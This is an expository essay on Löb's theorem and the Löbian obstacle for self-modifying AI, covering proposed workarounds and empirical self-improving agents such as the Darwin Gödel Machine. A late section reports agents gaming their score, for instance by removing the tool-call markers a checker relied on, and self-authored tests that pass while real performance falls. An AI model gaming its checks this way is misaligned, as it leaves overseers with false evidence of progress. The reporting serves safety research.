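Let T be a proof system (a set of axioms and inference rules) strong enough for basic arithmetic. A proof in T is a finite text, and any text can be encoded as a number, so "T proves P" is itself a statement of arithmetic that can appear in T's own proofs. Logicians write this statement as □P, and they write ⊢ P to report that T does prove P.

Löb's theorem is:

**if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.**

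T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts T will accept this implication for every P, including statements that T can't prove.

The derivation needs three standard conditions on provability:

1. If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P. When a proof exists, T can confirm by calculation that it is one.
2. ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Given a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P, we can join them to get a proof of Q, and T can show this.
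3. ⊢ □P → □□P. T can carry out the reasoning behind the first condition.

It also needs a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to □L → P. Roughly, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P". Such a sentence exists for any P, and it can refer to itself in much the same way as the candidate program that defeated a gate referred to its own text.

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then:

1. ⊢ L → (□L → P), because the two sides are equivalent.
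2. ⊢ □L → □(□L → P), by applying condition 1 to line 1 and then using condition 2.
3. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P), by condition 2 again.
4. ⊢ □L → □□L, by condition 3.
5. ⊢ □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □L → P, from line 5 and the supposition that ⊢ □P → P.
7. ⊢ L, because line 6 is equivalent to L.
8. ⊢ □L, by applying condition 1 to line 7.
9. ⊢ P, from lines 6 and 8.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is why Davis and Myreen needed a stronger logic than Milawa's to prove Milawa sound.

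The derivation uses only the three conditions and the sentence L from arithmetic, so the same problem can arise outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. For example, a logic of knowledge normally assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, or □P → P for every P, where □ now means "the agent knows". By Löb's theorem, the logic can then prove every statement, including false ones.

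### A controller that cannot approve its copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered agents that act only on proofs and asked when such an agent could approve a successor that works the same way.

The problem appears in a version of the heater controller where a clever but untrusted search program may suggest switching the heater on after each reading. The program must attach a proof in T that this is safe, meaning that the water will stay below 80 degrees until the next reading. If a simple checker finds the proof valid, the heater goes on. Otherwise it stays off. This follows a design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), in which an agent takes a default action unless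 it has a proof that another action is at least as good.

Suppose somebody offers the controller a new version of itself, with a faster search program but the same checker and the same T. The controller will install version 2 only if it has a proof in T that version 2 never switches the heater on when that is unsafe. The obvious proof has three steps:

1. The code of version 2 shows that it switches the heater on after a reading r only if its checker has accepted a proof in T that this is safe.
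2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whenever version 2 switches the heater on, it is safe.

An engineer who trusts T would accept this argument, and probably used the same one to justify building version 1. But version 1 has to carry out the argument inside T. If Safe(r) means "switching the heater on after a reading of r is safe", step 2 requires T to prove □Safe(r) → Safe(r) for every reading r. By Löb's theorem, T can do that only if it proves Safe(r) for every r, including 85. If T also contains accurate axioms about the tank, it proves that switching the heater on at 85 is not safe, so T is inconsistent.

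This is the Löbian obstacle. T proves the negation of Safe(85), but that does not solve the problem at 85 degrees unless T can also prove that it does not prove Safe(85). Such a proof would establish T's consistency, which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

Giving version 2 a stronger proof system doesn't help. Suppose version 2 uses a system T′ that proves everything T proves and perhaps more. If T could show that everything T′ proves is true, it could also show that everything T proves is true, and Löb's theorem would apply as before.

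Better knowledge of the tank doesn't help either. Fallenstein and Soares separate three things that the current agent must establish: that the action installs the successor, that the successor's default is at least as good as the current one, and that the successor's proofs lead to true conclusions. In their model, the agent can prove the first two, which are about the world, but it can't prove the third, for purely logical reasons.

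Adding step 2 to T as an axiom about T itself would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what such self-trust could lead to with an agent that has to press a button at some point, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning works at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

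### Three versions and three proof systems

If T is consistent, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that everything it proves is true, but T can prove this about a weaker system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a chain of systems. T₀ is an ordinary proof system with accurate axioms about the tank. T₁ is T₀ with extra axioms stating, for every statement P, that if T₀ proves P then P is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁. No system in the chain has an axiom about itself, so the derivation of a contradiction does not apply.

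Suppose version 1 of the controller uses T₂, and each successor moves one place down the chain:

| Version | Proof system | Successor it can approve by the three-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | One that acts on proofs in T₁ |
| 2 | T₁ | One that acts on proofs in T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ | None in this chain |

Version 1 reads version 2's code and finds that version 2 acts only on proofs in T₁. The extra axioms of T₂ state that whatever T₁ proves is true, so all three steps of the argument can be proved in T₂, and version 1 installs version 2.

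Version 1 does not have to examine version 3, which may not exist yet. Version 2 will decide whether to install version 3, and will do so only with a proof in T₁ that it is safe. Version 1 already trusts such proofs, so the requirement behind Schmidhuber's reply about later rewrites is met here.

Version 2 approves version 3 in the same way, using the axioms about T₀. Version 3 can still run the heater, because it can prove in T₀ that particular settings are safe. But it can't use this argument to approve a faster copy of itself, even though versions 1 and 2 each approved a successor of the same design. T₀ has no axiom for step 2, and Löb's theorem rules out proving that step.

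Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times. They take T₀ to be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and note that every system in the chain is consistent if ZFC plus one further axiom about very large sets is consistent. An agent that reaches T₀ could still approve a successor that used only basic arithmetic, because ZFC can prove that every theorem of basic arithmetic is true, but that successor would be able to prove much less.

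Designers can set the limit on the number of rewrites too high to matter in practice. An agent that rewrote itself once a second would exhaust a chain of a million systems in less than twelve days, but a short program can define a chain that starts at number 10¹⁰⁰, and no machine would reach its end. The more serious problem is that every successor has a weaker proof system than the one before, even if the rewrite only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. An agent in the chain also cannot use the three-step argument to approve a successor that has adopted a new axiom and can prove more than the agent can.

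### A copy in memory and a copy elsewhere

The three-step argument depends only on what version 2 will do and why, so it applies whether version 2 overwrites version 1, is stored in a file, or runs on another computer. In each case, version 1 must prove that whatever version 2 decides on the basis of its own proofs is safe, and step 2 fails for the same reason.

In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, an action specifies both what the agent does to the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state the agent is left in. Rewriting itself is then one action among others, and the agent has to regard its future versions as part of its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say more generally that any agent that is part of the world it acts on must reason about itself as it would about any other physical system. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems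 that verify their own soundness* (2013) states that an agent that builds a second agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make, and that a machine considering a change to its own source code faces the same issue.

A proof about a successor on a distant computer must also model the possibility that the hardware is faulty or that an intruder alters the successor. Storing code externally makes both problems worse, but the Löbian obstacle would be just as serious for a machine with no network connection or disk.

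The controller faces the same obstacle even if it keeps its present code. To prove today that it will act safely tomorrow, it has to reason about decisions it will base on proofs it hasn't found yet. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, choosing not to self-modify is no different in principle from choosing to do so.

### When the obstacle does not arise

The argument depends on three assumptions, and ordinary verified software usually avoids at least one of them.

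The obstacle assumes that the agent acts only on proofs. An engineer who is 99.9% confident in T can install version 2 without proving anything about T's soundness. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents could approve their successors. Fallenstein and Soares expect related problems in systems that don't use formal proofs, and the argument about the button hardly depends on how the agent reasons.

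The second assumption is that the agent needs general trust in its successor's reasoning because it can't examine each decision. If version 1 stayed in place and checked every proof that version 2 produced, there would be no obstacle. Given an actual proof in T that switching the heater on at 65 is safe, version 1 can adopt the conclusion without proving that all such proofs are reliable. The Airlock works this way, but version 1 then has to stay in place permanently.

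The agent also does not need general trust in the successor's proofs if it can prove the successor safe without relying on them. The test `r < 70` in front of version 2's heater switch would be enough. This works when somebody can describe the safe actions in advance. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, concerns successors far more intelligent than the agent that approves them. The agent has little hope of listing such a successor's decisions, so it has to rely on how the successor makes them.

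Milawa could avoid the obstacle when replacing its own proof checker because each replacement required a weaker proof. That proof concerned which formulas the new checker accepts, not whether they are true. Version 1 of the heater controller could likewise prove that version 2 acts only on conclusions that T supports, but it could not then prove that the water will stay below 80 degrees, as the specification requires.

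The third assumption is that the successor's proof system is at least as strong as the agent's own. Using a weaker one leads to the descending chain. Many successors, such as a compiler or packet filter approved by a powerful prover, need no proof system. The obstacle arises only when the successor must take over proving things from the agent.

### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

Schmidhuber discusses how Gödel's and Rice's theorems limit his Gödel machine, but he does not discuss Löb's theorem. Whether Löb's theorem blocks a rewrite depends on what the new program will do.

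Some rewrites avoid the problem because the new program no longer searches for proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. A program that only presses the lever is easy to analyse. The target theorem also compares the new program with the old one, which might find better rewrites if it kept running, but no rewrite could earn more than the maximum reward. A short proof may therefore be enough.

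Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which accepts a rewrite that provably makes things no worse. This version could adopt a program that behaves exactly as the old one would have, since identical actions have the same utility. That proof does not require any trust in the axioms, but such a rewrite doesn't achieve much.

The obstacle does affect rewrites that speed up the proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. But if the searcher affects the world only through the rewrites it finds, finding them sooner helps if they are good and hurts if they are harmful. In general, the machine can establish only that its axioms will prove these future rewrites beneficial. To conclude that they are beneficial, it needs □P → P for target theorems it hasn't yet found, and by Löb's theorem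 it can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. The general argument for a faster searcher therefore fails, although the machine might find a different proof in a particular case.

Fallenstein and Soares reach a similar conclusion from their own model. If their agent's default is to keep choosing actions by the same proof-based method, it is essentially a Gödel machine, and they warn that this makes target theorems very difficult to prove. In the heater example, the default was to leave the heater off, which is easy to evaluate. In a Gödel machine, the new program has to do better than the old one, which might go on to improve itself in ways the machine cannot predict.

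One possible defence is that a real machine has a limited lifetime and can only find proofs up to some length. Schmidhuber uses a similar argument to dismiss Rice's theorem as irrelevant to machines that deal with a limited number of events. For any fixed length N, T can indeed prove "if P has a proof of at most N symbols, then P is true" by checking every text of up to N symbols. If one of them is a proof of P, then T can prove P, and if none is, the condition is false and the statement holds automatically. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of up to 1,000 symbols, so this direct method is useless for a machine trying to save time.

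None of this makes the Gödel machine unsafe. If its axioms are true, the optimality theorem still guarantees that every rewrite it carries out is better than waiting. The likely failure is that it rarely rewrites anything important. Schmidhuber expected the machine to escape its slow initial search by improving the searcher, but Löb's theorem makes such improvements among the hardest to prove.

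## Proposed ways round the Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem prevents a controller from inferring "my successor's actions are safe" from "my successor acts only on proofs in T". Some proposals avoid this inference, while others replace it with a weaker one that the controller can justify.

### A fixed check on every action

The simplest proposal lets the successor reason however it likes, but puts a fixed check between it and the world. Suppose the heater warms the water by at most one degree per second, and nothing else warms it. After each reading r, version 2 of the controller asks to heat for d seconds. A routine in read-only memory decides:

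```
if r + d < 80 then heat for d seconds, then switch off
else leave the heater off
```

Version 1 can prove in T that version 2 is safe. Only one routine can operate the heater, and it heats the water only if r + d is below 80. The water never gets hotter than r + d, so it stays below 80. The proof relies on a fact about addition and doesn't depend on what version 2 can prove. Löb's theorem limits only what T can prove about its own proofs, so it doesn't apply here.

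Version 2 could use guesswork, a neural network or a proof system stronger than T. Even contradictory axioms would not endanger the tank. Version 2 can also install version 3 without a proof, because the routine will limit version 3 in the same way. The chain of successors can go on forever without any version having to accept a weaker proof system.

The successors can't act on discoveries that the routine doesn't allow for. Suppose version 2 finds that opening a cold-water valve halves the rate of warming. Heating from 70 degrees for 12 seconds would then bring the water to only 76, but the routine still calculates 82 and blocks the heating. An engineer could prove that a new rule about the valve is safe and then add it, but would have to do the same for every later discovery.

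A more flexible routine would accept any action that comes with a proof in T, but Löb's theorem would again prevent version 1 from approving that routine. The Airlock can accept actions on this basis because people decided to trust its proof system and the agent never has to approve a replacement.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

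### Successors that nobody can predict

The heater's routine prevents boiling but doesn't make version 2 do anything useful. If the specification also requires version 2 to achieve something difficult, version 1 has to rely on version 2's judgement.

Fallenstein and Soares use the term "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor whose choices the agent can't predict. Researchers call success at this "tiling". *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of his 2013 paper with Herreshoff, describes tiling agents as ones that approve the construction of very similar agents, which creates a repeating pattern.

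### An unspecified number of steps

The 2013 paper includes Benja Fallenstein's approach, called parametric polymorphism. It lets every version use the same proof system, but each version proves safety only for a limited, unspecified number of steps.

In a simplified version for the heater, T has a symbol κ that stands for some whole number. T also has the following axiom for every statement P(κ):

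**if κ is above 0 and T proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true.**

Each version switches the heater on only if it has a proof in T that the water will stay below 80 for the next κ steps. Version 1 can now approve version 2:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is above 0, installing version 2 takes one step, and the heater is off during that step.
3. Version 2 leaves the heater off, which is safe, until it has a proof in T that the water will stay below 80 for the next κ steps.
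4. By the new axiom, the water really will stay below 80 for κ − 1 steps after that.
5. Together with the step for installation, this makes at least κ steps.

The new axiom doesn't lead to a contradiction if T's other axioms are true. When κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true, so all of T's theorems are true. If they are true when κ is some number k, the axiom is also true when κ is k + 1, because P(κ − 1) is then P(k). By induction, T's theorems are true for every value of κ, so people who accept this argument can conclude that the tank is safe for any number of steps.

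The agent itself can't draw that conclusion, and we can't fix this by adding the axiom "κ is above 0" to T. T would then prove □P → P for every statement P that doesn't mention κ, and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove 0 = 1. The approach also covers only successors that use T, so version 1 can't use it to approve a successor that has adopted a new axiom.

Parametric polymorphism also stops an agent that must eventually press a button from putting it off forever. Suppose the agent acts only on a proof that, if κ is at least 10, someone will press the button within κ steps. This theorem is true when κ is 10, so someone presses the button within ten steps. However, the agent can't use the general argument to leave the job to a successor with the same rule, because after the hand-over that argument covers only values of κ from 11 upwards.

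The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that researchers can solve both the Löbian obstacle and the problem of endless waiting and still be dissatisfied, without having clearly explained what else they want.

### Model polymorphism in a proof assistant

Model polymorphism obtains a similar result from assumptions about very large sets, with no special axioms about the agent's own proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented it in HOL4, the proof assistant behind Milawa's soundness proof. They began with a single use of the principle "if φ is provable, then φ":

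1. They assumed that a certain kind of very large set exists, and used it to construct a model of HOL, the proof assistant's logic, inside HOL itself.
2. Everything provable in HOL is true in every model of HOL, so a provable statement φ is true in this one.
3. Their software proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.
4. Therefore φ is true.

This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because the conclusion depends on an assumption that HOL can't prove. Kumar had previously shown that a model of set theory in HOL is enough to give a model of HOL. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, the new contribution was to obtain the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

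One large set supports one step of trust, so an unlimited chain of successors needs an infinite hierarchy of such sets. For the heater, let C(n) mean that there are n such sets, each inside the next. Each version acts only if it has a proof in HOL that, for every n, if C(n) is true, the water will stay below 80 for the next n steps.

To approve version 2, version 1 assumes C(n + 1). The largest of the n + 1 sets contains the other n, so it provides a model of HOL in which C(n) is true. Whatever version 2 has proved is true in that model, so the water will stay below 80 for n steps after version 2 acts. Installation takes one more step, bringing the total to n + 1. This meets version 1's own requirement, and both versions use the same logic.

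To conclude that the real tank is safe indefinitely, people must believe C(n) for every n. Set theorists have studied such axioms widely and know of no contradiction in them, but the ordinary axioms of set theory can't prove them consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for proving theorems of this kind, not an agent that rewrites itself.

### Assertible instead of true

Nik Weaver, the mathematician who wrote *Paradoxes of rational agency*, weakens what an agent concludes from the existence of a proof. He adds a new property of statements, being assertible, which means roughly that a perfect justification exists. His axioms include these:

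- If P, then P is assertible.
- If P and "if P then Q" are both assertible, then Q is assertible.
- If every case of a general statement is assertible, then so is the general statement.

Weaver doesn't include an axiom for inferring P from "P is assertible", or assume that every statement is either assertible or not. Adding either would lead to a contradiction through a sentence that means "this sentence is not assertible".

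With these axioms, a system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and each step of a proof leads from assertible statements to another assertible statement. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system concludes that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true.

Weaver then gives agents a rule that if P would permit an action, "P is assertible" permits it too. Suppose an assistant tells the heater controller that it has proved in their shared system that heating at 65 is safe, but doesn't send the proof. The rule lets the controller infer that the statement is assertible and switch the heater on. Otherwise, the controller would have to obtain the proof and check every line, despite already knowing that the check would succeed. The same reasoning applies when the proof is too long to write out.

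Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. It isn't enough for the axioms to be consistent. For example, ordinary arithmetic stays consistent if we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", but Weaver's system would then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the rule could permit any action.

The rule works for an assistant that only proves theorems, but a successor that acts for itself is harder to approve. Weaver's solution uses a decreasing sequence of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on. Agent 1 acts on a proof that success is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). Agent 2 needs κ₂ repetitions, which is one fewer, so agent 1 can approve it. All the agents use the same proof system.

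However, an endless sequence that falls by one each time cannot start from an ordinary number. Any finite part can have ordinary values, which is enough to make the axioms consistent, but the whole sequence requires nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary one. The first agent's proof therefore establishes something much less clear than "this action will succeed". Weaver suspects that any solution to the problem as currently stated will have a similar oddity.

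### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes the condition a successor must satisfy. A program X must answer two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor after seeing Y's source code. The specification is that X and all later successors accept the chocolate.

Under the obvious definition, a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and only ever accepts good successors. A program X that accepts a successor Y when it finds a proof that Y is good can't approve a copy of itself. X would have to show that any program with a proof of goodness is good, including programs that refuse chocolate, and Löb's theorem prevents this.

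Payor's alternative definition requires less:

**a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that have a proof of being good in this same sense.**

X now looks for proofs of this new property. To approve its copy, it only has to check in the code that the copy accepts the chocolate and requires a proof from every successor. It doesn't have to show that the conclusions of those proofs are true. The definition refers to itself, but only in the part about what someone can prove, and standard methods make such a definition precise.

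A person who trusts the proof system can follow the chain of successors and conclude that they all accept the chocolate. X can't conclude this itself, because it knows only that each successor will come with a proof.

Payor acknowledges that the idea is at least 13 years old and that the method is brittle. For example, X rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving that a proof of the successor's goodness exists, without finding that proof. Anyone who trusted the proof system would consider that program just as reliable.

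### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that reasons with probabilities might need only the weaker belief that its future conclusions are probably right. But statements about its own probabilities can also cause contradictions. Let G be the statement "the agent gives G a probability below one half", and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Then it can't consistently give G any probability. If it gives G less than one half, it knows that G is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives G one half or more, it knows that G is false and should give it probability 0.

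Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this in 2013. Their system has access to its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. It gives G a probability of one half and assigns probability 1 to the statement that this value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around one half. It assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the statement that the value is slightly below one half. They proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists for all the statements in the system's language, but Demski and colleagues note that it is not feasible to compute.

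Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is computable but far too slow to use. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. If bets on a statement P and on "not P" each sold for 40 cents and paid a dollar if they won, a trader could buy both and be sure of a 20-cent profit. Logical induction adjusts its prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The prices may still be wrong, but any mistake that such a program could keep exploiting must eventually disappear.

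One consequence is a form of self-trust. As Payor describes it, if a logical inductor learns that its future self will give a statement probability p, its present probability for the statement approaches p as it runs for longer. For example, if it learned that it would later be 99% confident that heating at 65 degrees is safe, it would come to be about 99% confident now, even without knowing its future self's reasoning.

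This result concerns the long run. Payor points out that it keeps the total effect of bad influences on the inductor's beliefs finite, but a finite error can be enough to boil a tank. The result also concerns beliefs, whereas an agent has to estimate what would happen after actions it may never take. If the controller never heats the water at 85 degrees, experience never settles any bet about what would happen if it did.

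Demski and colleagues identify other gaps. The inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so an agent shouldn't base lasting commitments on them. At any time, the inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be too long to be among them. The agent therefore can't easily treat its own state of belief as something it has observed.

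### Agents that do not want to modify themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average score they expect from an action. In the paper, one version of an agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify that other version when it has the chance.

One proposal uses agents that follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they give it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but an agent that has already seen heads usually prefers to keep its $10. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would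 pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation at once. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the agent can't gain anything by modifying itself that it couldn't get by choosing the same behaviour directly. The proof is simple, but the agent has to plan everything in advance, so it makes no later judgements that it would need to trust.

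Their main theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time. Suppose the controller can either lock tomorrow's temperature at 60 degrees or let tomorrow's version choose. It expects a score of 6 at 55 degrees, 9 at 60 and 7 at 65. If it expects tomorrow's version to achieve the best score, it values both options at 9 and has no reason to lock the setting. The theorem generalises this argument under several assumptions:

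- The agent knows the rule it will use to make later choices, though not which choices it will make.
- The environment rewards what the agent does, not how it decides.
- Each self-modification fixes only one later choice.
- The agent's separate choices don't conflict. For example, it must not be stuck pressing a red button twice for $5 because it expects its other self to press red, when pressing green twice would earn $10.
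- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can currently identify.

The last assumption is very strong. If the controller allowed for a mistake by tomorrow's version and valued that version's choice at only 8, it would lock the temperature. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They acknowledge that the limits on self-modification are severe and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

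The theorem shows that the agent has no strict preference for changing itself, but does not show that the agent is safe. An agent with a harmful utility function could satisfy every assumption and keep its harmful aims. The theorem also has little relevance to self-improvement, because an agent that already expects its later choices to be the best available has little to gain from a better successor.

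*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed note, proposes a way to relax the last assumption. It lets the agent misjudge its later choices as long as the average error shrinks to zero. The simplest version of the result also requires choices in different situations to be statistically independent, and the note explores ways to remove that condition. Even if the proofs are correct, a shrinking average error doesn't rule out rare disasters. An agent could keep making serious mistakes forever, at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average error would still approach zero.

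### Systems that do not act on proofs

Critics object that practical AI systems don't act on proofs, so a limit on proof systems may not affect these AI systems. People also change their habits and plans without proving that their future selves will reason correctly.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a MIRI researcher's reply to this objection. The researcher wrote that the systems MIRI has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, and treated logic as a tool for studying self-trust in a setting where every assumption is explicit. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't establish that a practical system will face the same obstacle. Showing that would require a separate argument about how the system reasons.

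Another reply is that ordinary confidence may not be enough for a system that rewrites itself many times. If each of 1,000 rewrites has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the system, it has only about a 37% chance of avoiding corruption. Proofs could greatly reduce this risk. But doubts about T don't accumulate in the same way, because all 1,000 versions rely on the same T. An agent confident enough in T to accept one successor could accept a long chain of them.

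Demski and colleagues accept that tiling theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice. The fixed check on the heater is already practical for systems with a simple rule for which actions are safe, and it works whether the successor relies on proofs, probabilities or neither.

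## Testing in place of proof in current self-modifying agents

Self-modifying agents in use today try an update, measure the result, and keep the update if the result is good enough. They do not prove that the update is good. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because no version has to show that its successor's proofs lead to true conclusions. But a test covers only the cases someone tries, and an agent that rewrites itself may also be able to influence the test.

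### What changes and what decides

Most of these agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its prompts and tools and feeds the results back to it. The scaffold is the easiest part to change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, and Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running. Other agents change their prompts, their stored skills, or their records of past experience. A few systems also update the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

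The decision to keep a change often depends on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Some agents write their own tests, and some researchers use a statistical test instead of simply comparing scores.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues present a coding agent that edits its own source code. They dropped the original Gödel machine's proof requirement because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. A new testing tool, for example, might help one language model and confuse another. This is a good reason to give up on proofs of usefulness, but it doesn't apply to every safety property. Whether an agent can reach files outside its container doesn't depend on how well it uses a tool.

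The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its code to create a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
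4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score affects only how often the system builds on that agent. This is by design. In one run, the line that led to the best agent included two such drops in score. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse.

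The underlying language model stayed the same throughout. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems from real Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had, for instance, given themselves finer editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. Much of the improvement was not specific to one benchmark, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution.

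The Polyglot run also shows how selection can inflate a score. On the 50 tasks used to compare agents, the best agent scored 38%, about seven points more than on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. An agent picked from dozens for its score on 50 tasks probably owes part of that score to luck.

### An agent that games its score

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when none had run.

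To detect this, the researchers added special markers to real tool calls and checked whether the markers turned up in the model's own text. Agents that avoided the fault scored higher. But a score like this can rise while the fault remains. If an agent's code stopped producing the markers, the model could not copy them into its text, and the check would no longer detect the fault.

The researchers report that one agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem, even though they had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They hid the functions because agents gamed their scores this way more often when the functions were visible.

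The safeguards in these experiments mostly confined the agents. The agents ran in isolated environments with strict time limits, people monitored the changes, and the agents couldn't edit the rules for the archive or for choosing parents. The researchers found no harmful behaviour. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make unsafe behaviour worse with each generation, much as a bounded score can rise while the true score falls.

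### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can inadvertently make them easier. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such tests mislead. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari video games. Each model started with a weak program and a few tests, and revised both over ten rounds. The researchers also scored every program in a hidden evaluation, where the game behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

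For all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of these programs did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, GPT-5.5's program scored a perfect 1.00 on the model's tests, but its actual game score was 7.4, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human.

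Some models never found a good strategy. Others found one and then overwrote it, but their tests changed along with the program and still passed. Stricter rules about the tests didn't reliably help. In one version, a model could only make its tests harder, and in another, its program had to beat a trivial player. In Breakout, each rule gave worse results than no rule for four of the six models.

Guo and colleagues then added a gate that they call SEAL. It plays the current program and the candidate on hidden instances of the game, and accepts the candidate unless its score is clearly lower. The model learns only whether the gate accepted its candidate. If the gate rejects it, both the old program and the old tests return. A comparison in Breakout gave four models the same number of attempts under each rule:

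| Rule for accepting a candidate | Average final score | Average loss since the best round |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The model's own tests, with the old version restored after a failure | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

SEAL did best, but restoring the old version after a failure on the model's own tests already produced most of the gain. With only four models, the remaining difference is weak evidence that the hidden audit helps. The broader comparison favours SEAL more strongly. It improved the result in 9 of 12 combinations of other games and models and tied in two. Individual results varied a lot between runs.

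The paper also gives a general reason for wanting outside evidence. A gate can make two errors, rejecting a good update or accepting a harmful one. Suppose the probability of every event the agent can observe, such as "all my tests pass", differs by at most 10 percentage points between good and harmful updates. Then the two error rates add up to at least 90%, so one of them is at least 45%, however the agent interprets its evidence.

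An outside audit can still be wrong. In one run, SEAL accepted a program whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its hidden evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Small losses that the gate tolerates can also add up, because it compares each candidate with the latest version. With a tolerance of 5%, ten successive updates could lower the audit score by 40% without any being rejected. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this decline bio-creep.

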